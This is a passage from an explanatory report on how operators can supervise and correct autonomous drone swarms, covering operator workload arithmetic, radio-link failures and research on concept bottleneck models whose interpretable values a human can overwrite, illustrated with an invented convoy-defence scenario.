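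The command's approved mission covers building unmanned systems quickly, sustaining them and "winning the cost exchange", but does not mention what operators should understand. *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the two officials setting up the command intend to judge success by how fast a battlefield problem gets a working solution. They added that "urgency does not excuse imprecision", which an assessor could fairly cite when a programme has skipped its operator trials.

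The plans for training are more promising. Hegseth announced new military job categories and career paths for people who work with autonomous systems, and the November memo set a 4 December deadline for the Pentagon to direct the services on career fields in robotics. When the OFFSET team with five roles published its account in 2023, the US military had no job category for swarm operators. A permanent career would make the directive's training requirement easier to meet, provided the courses teach how swarms fail as well as how to launch them.

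Memos about offices and budgets understandably leave out the operator's display, and the directive still applies to any weapon these organisations buy. But the directive does not limit the number of robots per operator either, so an assessor has to work out that number for each system.

### The operator's time

Researchers call the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out. A rough estimate is

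fan-out ≈ *T* / *s*

where *T* is how long a robot can work before it needs attention and *s* is how long the operator spends on it each time. If a robot needs 30 seconds of help every five minutes, the fan-out is 10. Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that a person can control four to eight semi-autonomous robots. OFFSET reached much larger numbers because its operators mostly dealt with tactics, each of which could occupy a whole group of robots.

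Suppose each of the convoy's 24 interceptors sends the operator a query, such as "Is this aircraft friendly?", every four minutes, and each answer takes 15 seconds. The operator then receives six queries a minute, which take 90 seconds to answer. The fan-out, or the number of interceptors one operator can handle, is 240 / 15 = 16, eight fewer than the convoy has.

If the interceptors keep flying and raising queries while they wait for answers, the operator, who answers four a minute, falls behind by two queries a minute. After ten minutes, 20 queries are waiting, and a new one will wait about five minutes. If each interceptor instead pauses until it has an answer, the queue stops growing, but on average only 16 interceptors are working at any moment while the other eight wait for the operator.

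Sixteen interceptors would still be too many in practice, because they would take up all of the operator's time and queries do not arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random and each takes exactly *s* seconds, the average wait before the operator turns to a query is about

*W* = ρ*s* / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the fraction of the time that the operator is busy. With 12 interceptors, ρ is 0.75 and the average wait is about 22 seconds. With 15, ρ is 0.94 and the wait is nearly two minutes. Three more drones make the wait five times as long. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second covers more than a kilometre in 22 seconds, and another 750 metres while the operator decides.

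Even this is optimistic, because attackers tend to arrive together and several interceptors will then send queries at once. Robots can also join or leave the swarm during a mission, and *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) addresses the abrupt changes in workload that follow.

#### Grouping queries and correcting a whole team

The operator can save time by handling related queries together. Suppose the operator spends 10 of the 15 seconds finding the right part of the sky and taking in the picture, and only five judging the aircraft. Suppose also that three interceptors are tracking each doubtful aircraft, so the six queries in a minute concern only two aircraft.

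| Arrangement | Work per minute | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Answer each query separately | 6 × 15 = 90 s | The operator falls further behind every minute |
| Group six queries from the same part of the sky | 10 + (6 × 5) = 40 s | The first query may wait almost a minute for the group to fill |
| Give one answer per aircraft, for every interceptor tracking it | 2 × 15 = 30 s | One wrong answer misleads three interceptors |
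| Group the queries and give one answer per aircraft | 10 + (2 × 5) = 20 s | Queries wait, and wrong answers spread |

Correcting a team at once saves the most time, but the software must correctly determine whether the three interceptors are tracking the same aircraft. If an attacker flies close to the friendly surveillance drone, the software might mistake the two for one aircraft. The operator would look at the surveillance drone and correctly answer "friendly", and the interceptors would then let the attacker through. Testers should fly aircraft close together to see how often the software makes this mistake.

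The calculation also covers only the queries that interceptors raise. An interceptor that assigns high confidence to a wrong identification raises no query, so the operator has to find the error by watching. An operator who spends 20 seconds of each minute on queries has 40 seconds left to look for such errors, and one who spends all 60 seconds on queries has none.

An assessor should measure both *T* and *s* in trials rather than accept a contractor's estimates. The trials should include bad weather and unfamiliar aircraft, because both will probably make the interceptors unsure more often. They should also last as long as a real shift, because a tired operator may need more than 15 seconds. During OFFSET's two-hour session on 16 November, the operator's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100.

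### When the radio link fails

An operator can correct a drone only if the link works in both directions. The drone's query has to reach the operator with a picture good enough to check, and the operator's answer has to reach the drone in time.

OFFSET's links often failed without enemy interference. The robots used LTE, the technology behind 4G phones, and lost contact when something blocked their line of sight to the base station. On 17 November, in gusts of 28 miles per hour, drones of one model began falling from the sky almost as soon as the operator launched the mission. Team members were asking for the drones to be recalled, but the display was receiving no data from the robots, and the operator could not send orders until that was fixed. The recall began about six minutes after the launch.

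Teams in the Subterranean Challenge expected to lose contact with their robots. The robots explored beyond radio range, stored what they found and came back to upload it, and some dropped small relays along the way. Low bandwidth also limited how many robots a team could use. Kaufmann and colleagues tested up to 11 robots together but preferred six, so that robots returning with stored data would not overload the link. In the Brisbane runs, the researchers had placed relays around the course beforehand, so the operators' successes there depended on fairly good communications.

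Working out of contact suits a search much better than it suits the convoy, because a backpack will still be in the same place ten minutes later. If giving one answer per aircraft takes the operator 30 seconds of every minute, and jamming cuts the link for two minutes, a minute of work will be waiting when the link returns. New queries still take up half of the operator's time, so clearing the old ones takes another two minutes. By then, many of the aircraft in question will have reached the road or left, so the software should delete out-of-date queries.

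A partial failure may be harder to notice. Suppose the operator marks the surveillance drone as friendly, but the correction reaches only 18 of the 24 interceptors. The display shows "friendly", but six interceptors still treat the drone as an attacker. The display should show how many interceptors have confirmed the change. Interceptors could also pass the correction to their neighbours, but they would need to verify that it came from the operator, because an enemy could otherwise broadcast "friendly" for its own drones.

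Someone must also decide in advance what an interceptor does when nobody answers its query. Holding back may let an attacker reach the trucks, while attacking may destroy a friendly drone. The commander might reasonably let interceptors attack without an answer when they are defending the convoy, but make them hold back when they go ahead to strike vehicles, which may have people inside. Testers can check this choice by giving some interceptors a false identification, cutting the link before the operator can correct it, and recording what the swarm attacks.

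## How a concept model lets an operator read and overwrite its reasons

An operator can correct an interceptor's false identification only if the policy model contains an identification to correct. A concept model stores these identifications in one layer of the network, as numbers whose meanings people recognise.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived this older idea for modern networks. In one task, a network graded arthritis from knee x-rays by first predicting ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs, and then calculating the grade from those ten alone. The features are the concepts, and the layer that holds them is called a bottleneck because all the information used for the grade must pass through it. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value, and the model recalculates the grade.

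Zabounidis and colleagues applied the method to teams of robots, with funding from DARPA, the Air Force, the Army and others. They used a game of tag in which defenders guard a goal and can remove attackers by tagging them.

### From observation to action

At each time step, the model does four things.

1. The encoder *E* turns the robot's observation *z* into a list of features, *x* = *E*(*z*). It includes a recurrent layer, which carries information over from earlier time steps.
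2. The concept layer *C* turns the features into *j* predicted concept values, *v̂* = *C*(*x*). The hat marks a prediction, and *v* without a hat is the true value.
3. In a soft model, the residual layer *R* produces *k* further numbers, *w* = *R*(*x*), which have no assigned meaning. A hard model has no residual, so *k* = 0.
4. The action layers *F* combine the two lists and give each action *u* a probability, π(*u* | *z*) = *F*(*v̂*, *w*).

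Reward alone would not make the second step produce recognisable concepts, because any numbers that helped the team win would do. The training objective therefore includes a penalty for wrong concepts. Training maximises the average of

log π(*u* | *z*) × *A* − λ(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ⱼ)

The first part is the usual reward term, in which *A* is the action's advantage. Each *L* measures the error in one predicted concept, and λ, which Zabounidis and colleagues set to 10, determines how much these errors count relative to the reward term. For a quantity such as distance, *L* is the squared error. For a category, they used a penalty designed for rare cases. Without it, a model that met an attacker in one observation out of 100 could be 99 per cent accurate by always predicting "no attacker".

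If λ is too small, the labels lose their meaning. In one of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models with a low λ, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones made the grades slightly less accurate. When the concepts and actions are trained together, the network can also encode extra information in the decimals of a concept's value. For instance, it might give "attacker" a value of 0.91 for aircraft from the north and 0.93 for aircraft from the south, and an operator would read both as "attacker". Rounding yes-or-no concepts to 0 or 1 before they reach the action layers would prevent this.

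### Keeping the concepts out of the residual

A residual can make the display misleading. If it also records whether an aircraft is an attacker, the action layers can use that copy and ignore the value the operator sees. Zabounidis and colleagues tried to prevent this with whitening, a calculation that removes correlations. It takes the *j* + *k* concept and residual values for one observation as a single list *a*, and replaces it with

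*a*′ = *D*Λ^(−1/2)*D*ᵀ(*a* − μ)

Here μ is the average list over a batch of observations. *D* contains the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together, and Λ contains its eigenvalues. The calculation rotates the data into uncorrelated directions, gives each direction the same spread, and rotates the data back. Full whitening would remove all correlation between the numbers in the list. The researchers ran only two rounds of a step-by-step version, so some correlation could remain, because more rounds tended to make training less stable.

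Even full whitening could leave information about a concept in the residual, because correlation measures only straight-line relationships. Suppose a concept gives an aircraft's direction as −1 for left, 0 for ahead and 1 for right, each equally often, and a residual number holds the square of that value. The two are uncorrelated, but the residual still shows whether the aircraft is ahead.

The same group tested for such leaks in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2023). They gave bird-identification models the concepts from a different, randomly chosen photograph. A model with no residual then named the right species 2 per cent of the time, as expected if it relies on concepts. A whitened model with a residual was still right 60 per cent of the time. Minimising mutual information, a measure of any statistical dependence,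 reduced this to 19 per cent. Leakage remains a research problem, and *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests penalties meant to reduce it within the concept layer.

Whitening also removes the correlations between concepts, even though some concepts, such as "distance" and "within range", should be correlated.

### Overwriting one value

Concept correction replaces the predicted list *v̂* with a corrected list *v̄* and leaves the rest of the model alone:

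π(*u* | *z*, *v̄*) = *F*(*v̄*, *w*)

In an invented case, one interceptor has met the friendly surveillance drone and must either intercept it or hold back. Its hard model has three concepts, and its action layers calculate

score = 6*v*₁ + 2*v*₂ − 6*v*₃ − 5

The probability of intercepting is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The operator changes only the first concept.

| | Predicted | After the overwrite |
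|---|---|---|
| *v*₁: the aircraft is an attacker | 0.9 | 0 |
| *v*₂: it is within range | 1 | 1 |
| *v*₃: another interceptor is already pursuing it | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 2.4 | −3 |
| Probability of intercepting | 92% | 5% |

Now suppose the model is soft and adds 4*w* to the score, where *w* is a residual number that rises to 1 whenever something flies towards the trucks. The surveillance drone is returning to the convoy, so *w* is 1. After the same overwrite, the score is 1 and the probability of intercepting is still 73 per cent. The display shows "friendly", and the operator cannot find out why the interceptor is still attacking.

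If the interceptor picked an action at random from these probabilities ten times a second, even the hard model's 5 per cent would give it a 38 per cent chance of choosing to intercept at least once in the first second. It should take the more probable action instead.

The correction also has to last. The robot makes new predictions at every time step, and overwriting a concept does not change what the network has stored about the aircraft, because the recurrent layer comes before the concept layer. In the tag experiments, a program that knew the true values supplied corrections at every step. A person could not do that, so the software would have to keep applying the corrected value. It would also have to attach the value to the aircraft rather than to its position in the list. Otherwise, when the surveillance drone lands and a real attacker takes its place in the list, the software would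 label the attacker "friendly".

### The designer's choices

#### Which concepts

The hard models in the tag game used five concepts.

| Concept | What it records | Values for *n* opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Whether the robot is close enough to each opponent to tag it, and facing it to within 36 degrees | 2*n* |
| Strategy | Whether the attackers are coming from the left, from the right or at random | 3 |
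| Target | Which opponent the robot is pursuing | *n* |
| Orientation | The angle to each opponent | *n* |
| Position | The distance to each opponent | *n* |

(The paper's appendix gives Target 2*n* values, but the published model sizes fit only *n*.)

An operator who overwrites Range, Orientation or Position is correcting a fact. Strategy is a guess about the enemy's plan, and the operator may have better intelligence about that plan than the robot does. Target is the robot's choice of whom to chase, so overwriting it amounts to giving an order, which is called redirecting in the four kinds of correction. An assessor should not count a display full of values like Target as evidence that the operator can correct the swarm's beliefs.

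A short list of concepts is easier to read and needs fewer labels, but a hard model cannot respond to anything the list leaves out. If the interceptors sent ahead to strike vehicles have no concept for "civilians on board", an operator who sees civilians in a truck has no value to change for them. The operator could mark the truck as "friendly" to save them, but the swarm might then start to protect it as part of the convoy.

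#### Who supplies the true values

In the tag game, a program supplied the true concept values from the simulation. This takes little effort and can cover things that no sensor detects directly, such as the attackers' strategy, which the researchers had chosen themselves. But the labels are only as realistic as the simulator. The robots also received everyone's position and speed as numbers, so predicting distance was much easier than it would be from an interceptor's camera images.

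People can label real recordings instead, so that the training data includes real weather and aircraft. Labeling takes time but may reduce the data needed. One of Koh and colleagues' x-ray models matched an ordinary network while using about a quarter as much training data.

Human labels can also be inconsistent. The labels on the bird photographs were so noisy that the researchers gave every bird of a species the majority label. If most crows were labeled as having black wings, for example, all crows were given that label. The equivalent for the convoy would be to label every quadcopter of a certain model as an attacker because most of them are. If the friendly surveillance drone is the same model, it would be labeled an attacker too, and training would produce the mistake that the operator later has to correct.

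#### Hard or soft

Nobody can list everything a robot needs to know, so a soft model adds a residual that lets the network use other information, such as how an aircraft wobbles in the wind. Zabounidis and colleagues gave their soft models only Range, Strategy and Target, and left the residual to carry the missing information about angles and distances. With two opponents, the soft model had nine concept values and 23 residual numbers. With five, it had 18 concept values and 78 residual numbers, so the operator could read less than a fifth of the values that reached the action layers.

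A hard model shows the operator every input to the decision, and it keeps no hidden copy of the original value that could counteract a correction. The hard models also won more often in simulation, but that result depends on the researchers knowing the game well enough to choose a sufficient set of concepts. Choosing one may be harder for the convoy, which is less predictable than a game of tag.

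A designer could use a hard model to decide whether to engage an aircraft and a soft one to fly the interceptors. The operator could then correct everything the decision to use force depends on, but would not know exactly why an interceptor made a particular turn on the way.

#### One value per robot or one for the team

In the tag game, each defender predicts its concepts from its own observation. The predictions therefore still work when the radio fails, and an operator can correct one robot that has a poor view without changing the others. Disagreements also show the operator which classifications to check, such as when 20 interceptors classify an aircraft as friendly and four classify it as an attacker.

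Shared values have the advantage of being far fewer. If each of 24 interceptors separately classifies 24 aircraft, the team holds 576 classifications. A shared list needs only 24, but the robots must first agree on which aircraft is which. Some concepts, such as the distance to an attacker, cannot be shared directly because they differ for each interceptor.

### 2,952 values

The tag models had 13 concept values per robot for two opponents, 18 for three and 28 for five. These sizes fit the formula 5*n* + 3, where *n* is the number of opponents. If both teams are the same size, a whole team has *n*(5*n* + 3) values.

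| Robots on each side | Values per robot | Values for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 26 |
| 3 | 18 | 54 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 |
| 24 (extrapolation) | 123 | 2,952 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the largest test was five against five. It assumes that designers would keep the same concepts and that every robot would track every opponent. The team's total grows roughly with the square of team size, so doubling both sides nearly quadruples it.

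There are somewhat fewer answers to read than numbers, because Range uses two numbers for one yes-or-no answer and Target uses 24 numbers to pick one opponent. Each robot has 3*n* + 2 answers, which comes to 74, or 1,776 for the team. An operator who read one answer per second would need almost half an hour, and all the answers would be out of date by then.

The display therefore has to show only some of the answers. It could show just Strategy, Target, and the range, angle and distance of the opponent that each robot is pursuing, which is five answers per robot and 120 for the team. That would help the operator notice an interceptor chasing the surveillance drone, but it would hide the opposite mistake, in which no interceptor pursues a real attacker because all 24 have misclassified it. A better filter might also show aircraft that the robots disagree about, or unpursued aircraft close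 to the trucks.

### Finding out whether robots cooperate

The concepts in the tag game mainly describe opponents, but an assessor also needs to know how the robots depend on each other. *Concept-Based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) investigates this by overwriting concepts. Its simulated robots also acted on concepts alone, but Grupen and colleagues deliberately replaced the robots' concept predictions with uninformative values to see what would stop working.

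Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), demonstrates the method in a cooking game. One pair of agents had divided the kitchen between them, and their score collapsed when the researchers erased each agent's predictions about its partner. In another pair, each agent cooked on its own side, and the same change did not lower the score. The cooperating agents relied almost entirely on which way the partner was facing. Agents retrained without that concept relied instead on whether the partner was holding soup.

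Testers could do the same with the interceptors before fielding. If erasing the neighbours' positions changes nothing, the interceptors are not using those positions to coordinate, even if the swarm looks well organised. If performance depends on a single signal, testers know what to jam or distort in the next trial. Testers need to choose the replacement values carefully, because a value absent from the training data could by itself make performance collapse. The thesis checked this for the orientation result by also using realistic values, and the result held.

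Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put the concepts at team level. Their method, CMQ, trains each agent to estimate the value of its own actions, and a mixing network combines the estimates into a score for the team. The network has 16 "cooperation concepts", each with a probability *p* of being active. For each concept it calculates

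*Q̂* = *pQ*⁺ + (1 − *p*)*Q*⁻

where *Q*⁺ and *Q*⁻ are the values with the concept active and inactive. In the paper's example, an expert changes *p* from 0.1 to 1. If *Q*⁺ were 10 and *Q*⁻ were 2, that would raise *Q̂* from 2.8 to 10.

CMQ may help a developer study teamwork, but it does not let an operator correct concepts during a mission. Its mixing network assigns credit during training. In use, each agent chooses the action it estimates to have the highest value, so overwriting a concept in the mixing network would change the team's score without changing what any robot does next. The 16 values for the whole team would fit easily on a display, but the paper gives none of the concepts a plain-language name.

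### Readable rules and automatic choice

A hard model shows which facts the robot is acting on but not how it weighs them, because the action layers are still a neural network. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) introduces SCoBots, a design that makes this weighing readable too. It identifies objects and their properties, calculates relations between them, such as distance and speed, and then picks an action with a decision tree. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right when the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

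This exposed a mistake in Pong, where the player should follow the ball. The tree was using the height of the opponent's paddle, which followed the ball with a correlation of over 99 per cent. Ordinary networks had learned a similar shortcut, and all these agents fell to the level of random play when the researchers hid the opponent. Maps of what the ordinary networks attended to had looked sensible, highlighting the ball and both paddles. The researchers removed the opponent from the concepts and trained again, and the new agent could play with the opponent visible or hidden. Because this fix required retraining, it would not have helped an operator in the middle of a game.

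Relations would suit the convoy, where "closing on the trucks" tells an operator more than an aircraft's position does. But SCoBots played single-agent games and got near-perfect object data from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) replaced that source with components trained without labels, but still used Atari games.

Choosing the concepts by hand is slow, and Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automated it. Their algorithm picks a limited number of yes-or-no concepts from a longer list written by people or a language model. A concept is worth keeping if the robot would otherwise confuse situations that call for different actions. For two situations *s* and *s*′, the algorithm measures

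*D*(*s*, *s*′) = max over *u* of |*Q*(*s*, *u*) − *Q*(*s*′, *u*)|

where *Q* is the expected total reward after action *u*. Let ε be the largest such difference between any two situations that the chosen concepts describe identically. The researchers prove that, with perfectly predicted concepts, the best policy model using them loses at most 2ε / (1 − γ)² in expected reward.

With a typical γ of 0.99, that limit is 20,000ε. A robot that earns between zero and one point per time step can collect at most 100 points after discounting, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.005. The experiments are better evidence. With imperfect concept predictions, the algorithm's choices did at least as well as simpler selection methods and made corrections more useful in all four games tested, each of which had a single agent.

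For a weapon, a more basic problem is that the algorithm selects concepts by their relevance to the reward. If the simulator never penalised the interceptors for hitting a vehicle carrying civilians, the algorithm would drop "civilians on board" as irrelevant. The commander's limits and the laws of war should therefore determine some of the concepts before any software chooses the rest.

### Explaining a finished model instead

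All of these designs require the developer to build in the concepts before or during training. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025) argues instead for explaining ordinary networks after training, which works on existing models and does not restrict their design. The paper says that built-in designs are hard to scale to many agents, often reduce performance and fail to capture emergent behaviour. In the tag game, building in the concepts did not reduce performance, but this was shown only for teams of up to five.

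Their point about emergent behaviour is harder to answer. In *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, Mi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated prey with a reward for little more than avoiding capture and saving energy. The prey began to move in groups. To find out why, the researchers placed an invisible virtual animal at each point in the simulated space and recorded what the trained model would do there. The resulting map showed that prey converged on the lines where the two nearest predators were equally far away. A designer would probably not have put "distance from the line between predators" on a list of concepts. A similar map might show testers that the interceptors drift towards the gap between two attackers and leave the trucks.

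After-the-fact methods are weaker when the operator needs to change something. Koh and colleagues tried to recover bird features from an ordinary network's internal numbers and got about 9 per cent of them wrong, compared with 3 per cent for concept models. They also noted that finding a combination of numbers that predicts a concept does not show how to change that concept alone. Newer techniques have narrowed this gap. Poupart and colleagues cite activation steering, which alters a network's internal numbers as it runs. Other researchers have used it to make an agent favour different goals, but that is still much less precise than telling one interceptor that one aircraft is friendly.

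Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of finished models can be illusory and that there is usually no correct explanation to check them against. The attention maps in Pong were an example. For the convoy, the two approaches suit different people. Testers have weeks to map the swarm's responses and check every suspected pattern in the simulator. The operator has only seconds, and needs a value that the interceptor is known to act on and a way to change it.

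## What tests of concept correction have found

Changing a concept's value is useful only if the robots then behave better, and few researchers have measured this on a team. Grupen and colleagues overwrote concepts to detect coordination, not to fix errors. Ge and colleagues describe a correction for teams in StarCraft II but don't report measuring its effect. The main evidence is still a game of tag that Zabounidis and colleagues ran in simulation and with real robots. In that game, correction worked very well when a program corrected every concept, and much less well when it corrected only some.

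### The game of tag

The attackers win if any attacker reaches the goal, and the defenders win if they tag every attacker or time runs out. Only the defenders learned, while the attackers followed one of three fixed strategies, with some variation each time.

The researchers trained a hard model, a soft model and a model without concepts for teams of two, three and five, and tested each in 100 simulated games. They then put four small wheeled robots, two a side, in a play area six feet square. A motion-capture system supplied each robot's position and heading, and each model played 20 games with no further training. In the corrected games, a program with access to the true concept values overwrote every wrong prediction at every time step.

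| Defenders' win rate | Hard | Hard, corrected | Soft | Soft, corrected | No concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 2 against 2 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Simulated, 3 against 3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Simulated, 5 against 5 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

In simulation the hard model made few mistakes, so there was little to correct. On real robots, its typical error in the angle to an opponent rose from about 18 degrees to 107, and it misidentified the strategy 53 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent. With the true values in place of its concept predictions, it won 19 games out of 20 instead of five. Zabounidis and colleagues infer that the distribution shift mainly impaired the part of the network before the concepts, and that the layers after them still worked.

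On the real robots, the model without concepts won more often than either uncorrected concept model. It drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever its opponents did, so bad information about them could not hurt it. Anyone who compared only the uncorrected win rates would have ranked it first.

The soft model won two real games without correction and none with it. The program could not correct the soft model's residual, nor could it correct Orientation or Position, because the soft model had no such concepts. When the program corrected only the other three concepts in the hard model, which has no residual, that model won just four games. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the soft model's failure came from the residual.

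Another reason for caution about the 0.95 is that the robots already received the positions and headings needed to calculate the angle and distance to an opponent with simple trigonometry. An engineer could have built in the formula, so that no operator was needed to correct these two concepts. No such formula can distinguish an attacker from a friendly drone. The corrections also came from a program, at a pace no person could have matched.

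Overwriting a value changed the robots' behaviour in the expected direction. In simulation, forcing Strategy to "left" made defenders move left, and forcing Range to "in range" made them tag far more often. Other models respond less reliably. *Prism* (2026) reports on an agent for the board game Go that assigns one concept to each position. Overriding that concept changed the agent's move in 69.4 per cent of 2,500 trials. In the rest it had no visible effect, which is sometimes harmless because two concepts can call for the same move.

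The same experiments suggest that an operator can't use how often a concept appears to judge whether it needs watching. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves under its most common concept with random ones, its win rate dropped by 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for a concept that was active less than half as often lowered the win rate by 48.2 points.

The choice of concepts also affects how much correction can achieve. Raman and colleagues deliberately undertrained agents for four simple games, then corrected a random selection of the agents' concepts. After correction, agents using the concepts their algorithm had picked scored 87 per cent higher than agents using any alternative set in one game, but only 0.5 per cent higher in another.

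### Correcting some values and not others

On the real robots, the hard model's results depended heavily on which concepts the program corrected.

| Concepts corrected | Win rate, real robots | Win rate, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Everything except Strategy | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Orientation and Position only | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| All five | 0.95 | 0.84 |

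The real robots won one fewer game out of 20 with three of the five concepts corrected than with none corrected. That difference could easily be luck, but correcting the three concepts clearly did not help. More surprisingly, robots given true values for Range and Target as well as Orientation and Position won four fewer games than robots given only Orientation and Position (third and fourth rows).

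Zabounidis and colleagues give two reasons. First, correcting Range and Target but not Strategy worsened the model's predictions of Strategy, presumably because the robots now moved differently and got into situations where the attackers' plan was harder to recognise. Second, the 0.80 is partly accidental, because robots with only Orientation and Position corrected collided with others more often. This made those others easier to tag, but a convoy commander would not want interceptors to succeed that way.

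Partial correction can also do harm because two wrong values may cancel each other out. Suppose the invented interceptor, whose score for attacking an aircraft was 6*v*₁ + 2*v*₂ − 6*v*₃ − 5, meets the friendly surveillance drone again. It misclassifies the drone as an attacker and wrongly registers another interceptor as already chasing it.

| | Predicted | Operator corrects *v*₃ only | Operator corrects both |
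|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁: the aircraft is an attacker | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| *v*₂: it is within range | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *v*₃: another interceptor is pursuing it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | −3.6 | 2.4 | −3 |
| Probability of intercepting | 3% | 92% | 5% |

The operator entered a true value, and the interceptor attacked a friendly drone that it would otherwise have left alone. Software could reduce this risk by showing the resulting action before a correction takes effect, or by having the operator confirm all the values for one aircraft together. Either would take more of the operator's time.

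A larger experiment found a similar drop in accuracy. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) had models sort pictures of cartoon robots into two made-up types by features such as foot shape. One recent design, ProbCBM, was right 86.1 per cent of the time without correction. Its accuracy fell to 83.3 per cent when it was given the true values of up to three uncertain concepts per picture, and correcting all the concepts only returned it to 86.1 per cent. ProbCBM stores some of the picture's detail along with each concept. Correcting a concept removed that detail and, if the model detected the concept badly, replaced it with almost nothing useful.

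Correction can also improve accuracy overall while making some right decisions wrong. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test on a general picture classifier in which researchers used concept labels to decide which values to change. Accuracy rose from 81.74 to 87.06 per cent. The edits fixed 41.08 per cent of the wrong answers but made 2.67 per cent of the right ones wrong. For 10,000 pictures, that is about 750 mistakes removed and 218 added. In a swarm, the added mistakes might endanger friendly drones that were safe before the correction.

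### Leakage

A correction can also fail because of leakage, the hidden information that a concept's value may carry. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to decide whether the person in a picture is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its value for "young". Leakage may not make the model's answers worse, so ordinary accuracy tests can miss it.

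The same paper proposes a measure. It ranks the *k* concepts by how closely their true values are related to the answer, least related first. For each number ℓ from 1 to *k*, it compares how well the answer can be predicted from the first ℓ learned values and from the first ℓ true values. If the learned values do better, they contain something extra, and the size of the advantage is gap_ℓ. The measure is then

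LEAK = (1 / *kZ*) × (sum over ℓ of max(gap_ℓ, 0))

where *Z* scales the result so that 0 means no leakage and values near 1 mean a great deal. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, offer another measure based on information theory. They tested it mainly on synthetic data, and the stability of its results depended on which classifier they used.

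Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler test that would suit an assessor. They rounded each model's own concept answers to yes or no and fed them back in. Rounding doesn't change any answer, so a model that relies only on the answers should perform as before. In models that had learned their concepts from automatic labels, accuracy fell by about as much as it did when the researchers replaced the answers with the true values. These models had been relying on the decimals, which any correction removes.

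One concept model was trained on labels supplied by CLIP, a program that matches pictures with text. Its accuracy fell from 71.9 per cent to 53.6 per cent, little better than chance, when the researchers replaced all of its concept values with true ones. A company that labels its interceptors' training pictures automatically to save money could end up with a swarm that performs worse whenever the operator corrects it.

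Testers could apply the rounding test to the interceptors in a simulator. They would record the values for "attacker", round them, feed them back and check whether the swarm behaves differently. The test doesn't work for concepts such as distance, where the decimals are supposed to matter.

Developers can also build the rounding into the model, though *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls this remedy for leakage ad hoc. Closing off the hidden routes also carries a risk, because interceptors that really act on "friendly" will act on it even when the operator is mistaken. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) compared several designs and found that models which bypassed their concepts less gained more from right corrections and lost more from wrong ones.

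### Concepts missing from the list

Zabounidis and colleagues tested how gaps in the concept list affect performance by training hard models on shorter lists. Removing Orientation and Position lowered the win rate in simulated two-against-two games from 0.83 to 0.23. A soft model with the same short list and a residual to fill the gaps reached 0.51.

In the experiment with cartoon robots, the concept list had a gap that a careful designer could easily leave. The correct classification depended on whether a robot's feet were pointed or flat. The training pictures showed six of the ten varieties of foot, and the list had a concept for each of those six. Four in ten of the test pictures showed one of the other varieties. For these pictures, the true value of every foot concept was "no", so the model had no way to represent whether the feet were pointed. With every listed concept corrected, it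 classified 77 per cent of these pictures and 92 per cent of the rest correctly. When the list instead had a single, broader concept for the shape of the feet, the figures were 91 and 93 per cent.

The convoy's designers would make the same mistake if they listed every known model of attack drone. A new model would match none of them, so the operator would have no concept to switch on. "Attacker" is a better concept because it still applies to a drone nobody has seen before, even if the interceptor misclassifies it at first.

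A listed concept can also have no influence on the model's output. Skirzyński and colleagues tried a rule that in effect stopped the model from using one concept, whether the robot had knees. The model had detected knees no better than chance, so accuracy before correction went up. But the gain from correcting every concept fell from about eight percentage points to one or two, because knees were what most often needed correcting. A contractor who tunes a model to score well without correction may therefore remove much of the accuracy an operator's corrections could have added.

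#### Bypasses under distribution shift

Many newer designs deal with missing concepts as the soft model does, by letting other information bypass the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that these bypasses can undermine correction when conditions change, a problem they call leakage poisoning. When they added speckled noise to pictures, a standard concept model with all its concepts corrected did as well on the noisy pictures as on clean ones. A popular design with a bypass did significantly worse on the noisy ones, because the noise had also corrupted the information in the bypass, which no one could correct.

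Their remedy, MixCEM, reduces the bypass when the model is unsure. Each concept has a fixed part *c̄*, which is the same for every picture, and a residual part *r* that depends on the picture. The model combines them as

*c* = *c̄* + (1 − *H*) × *r*

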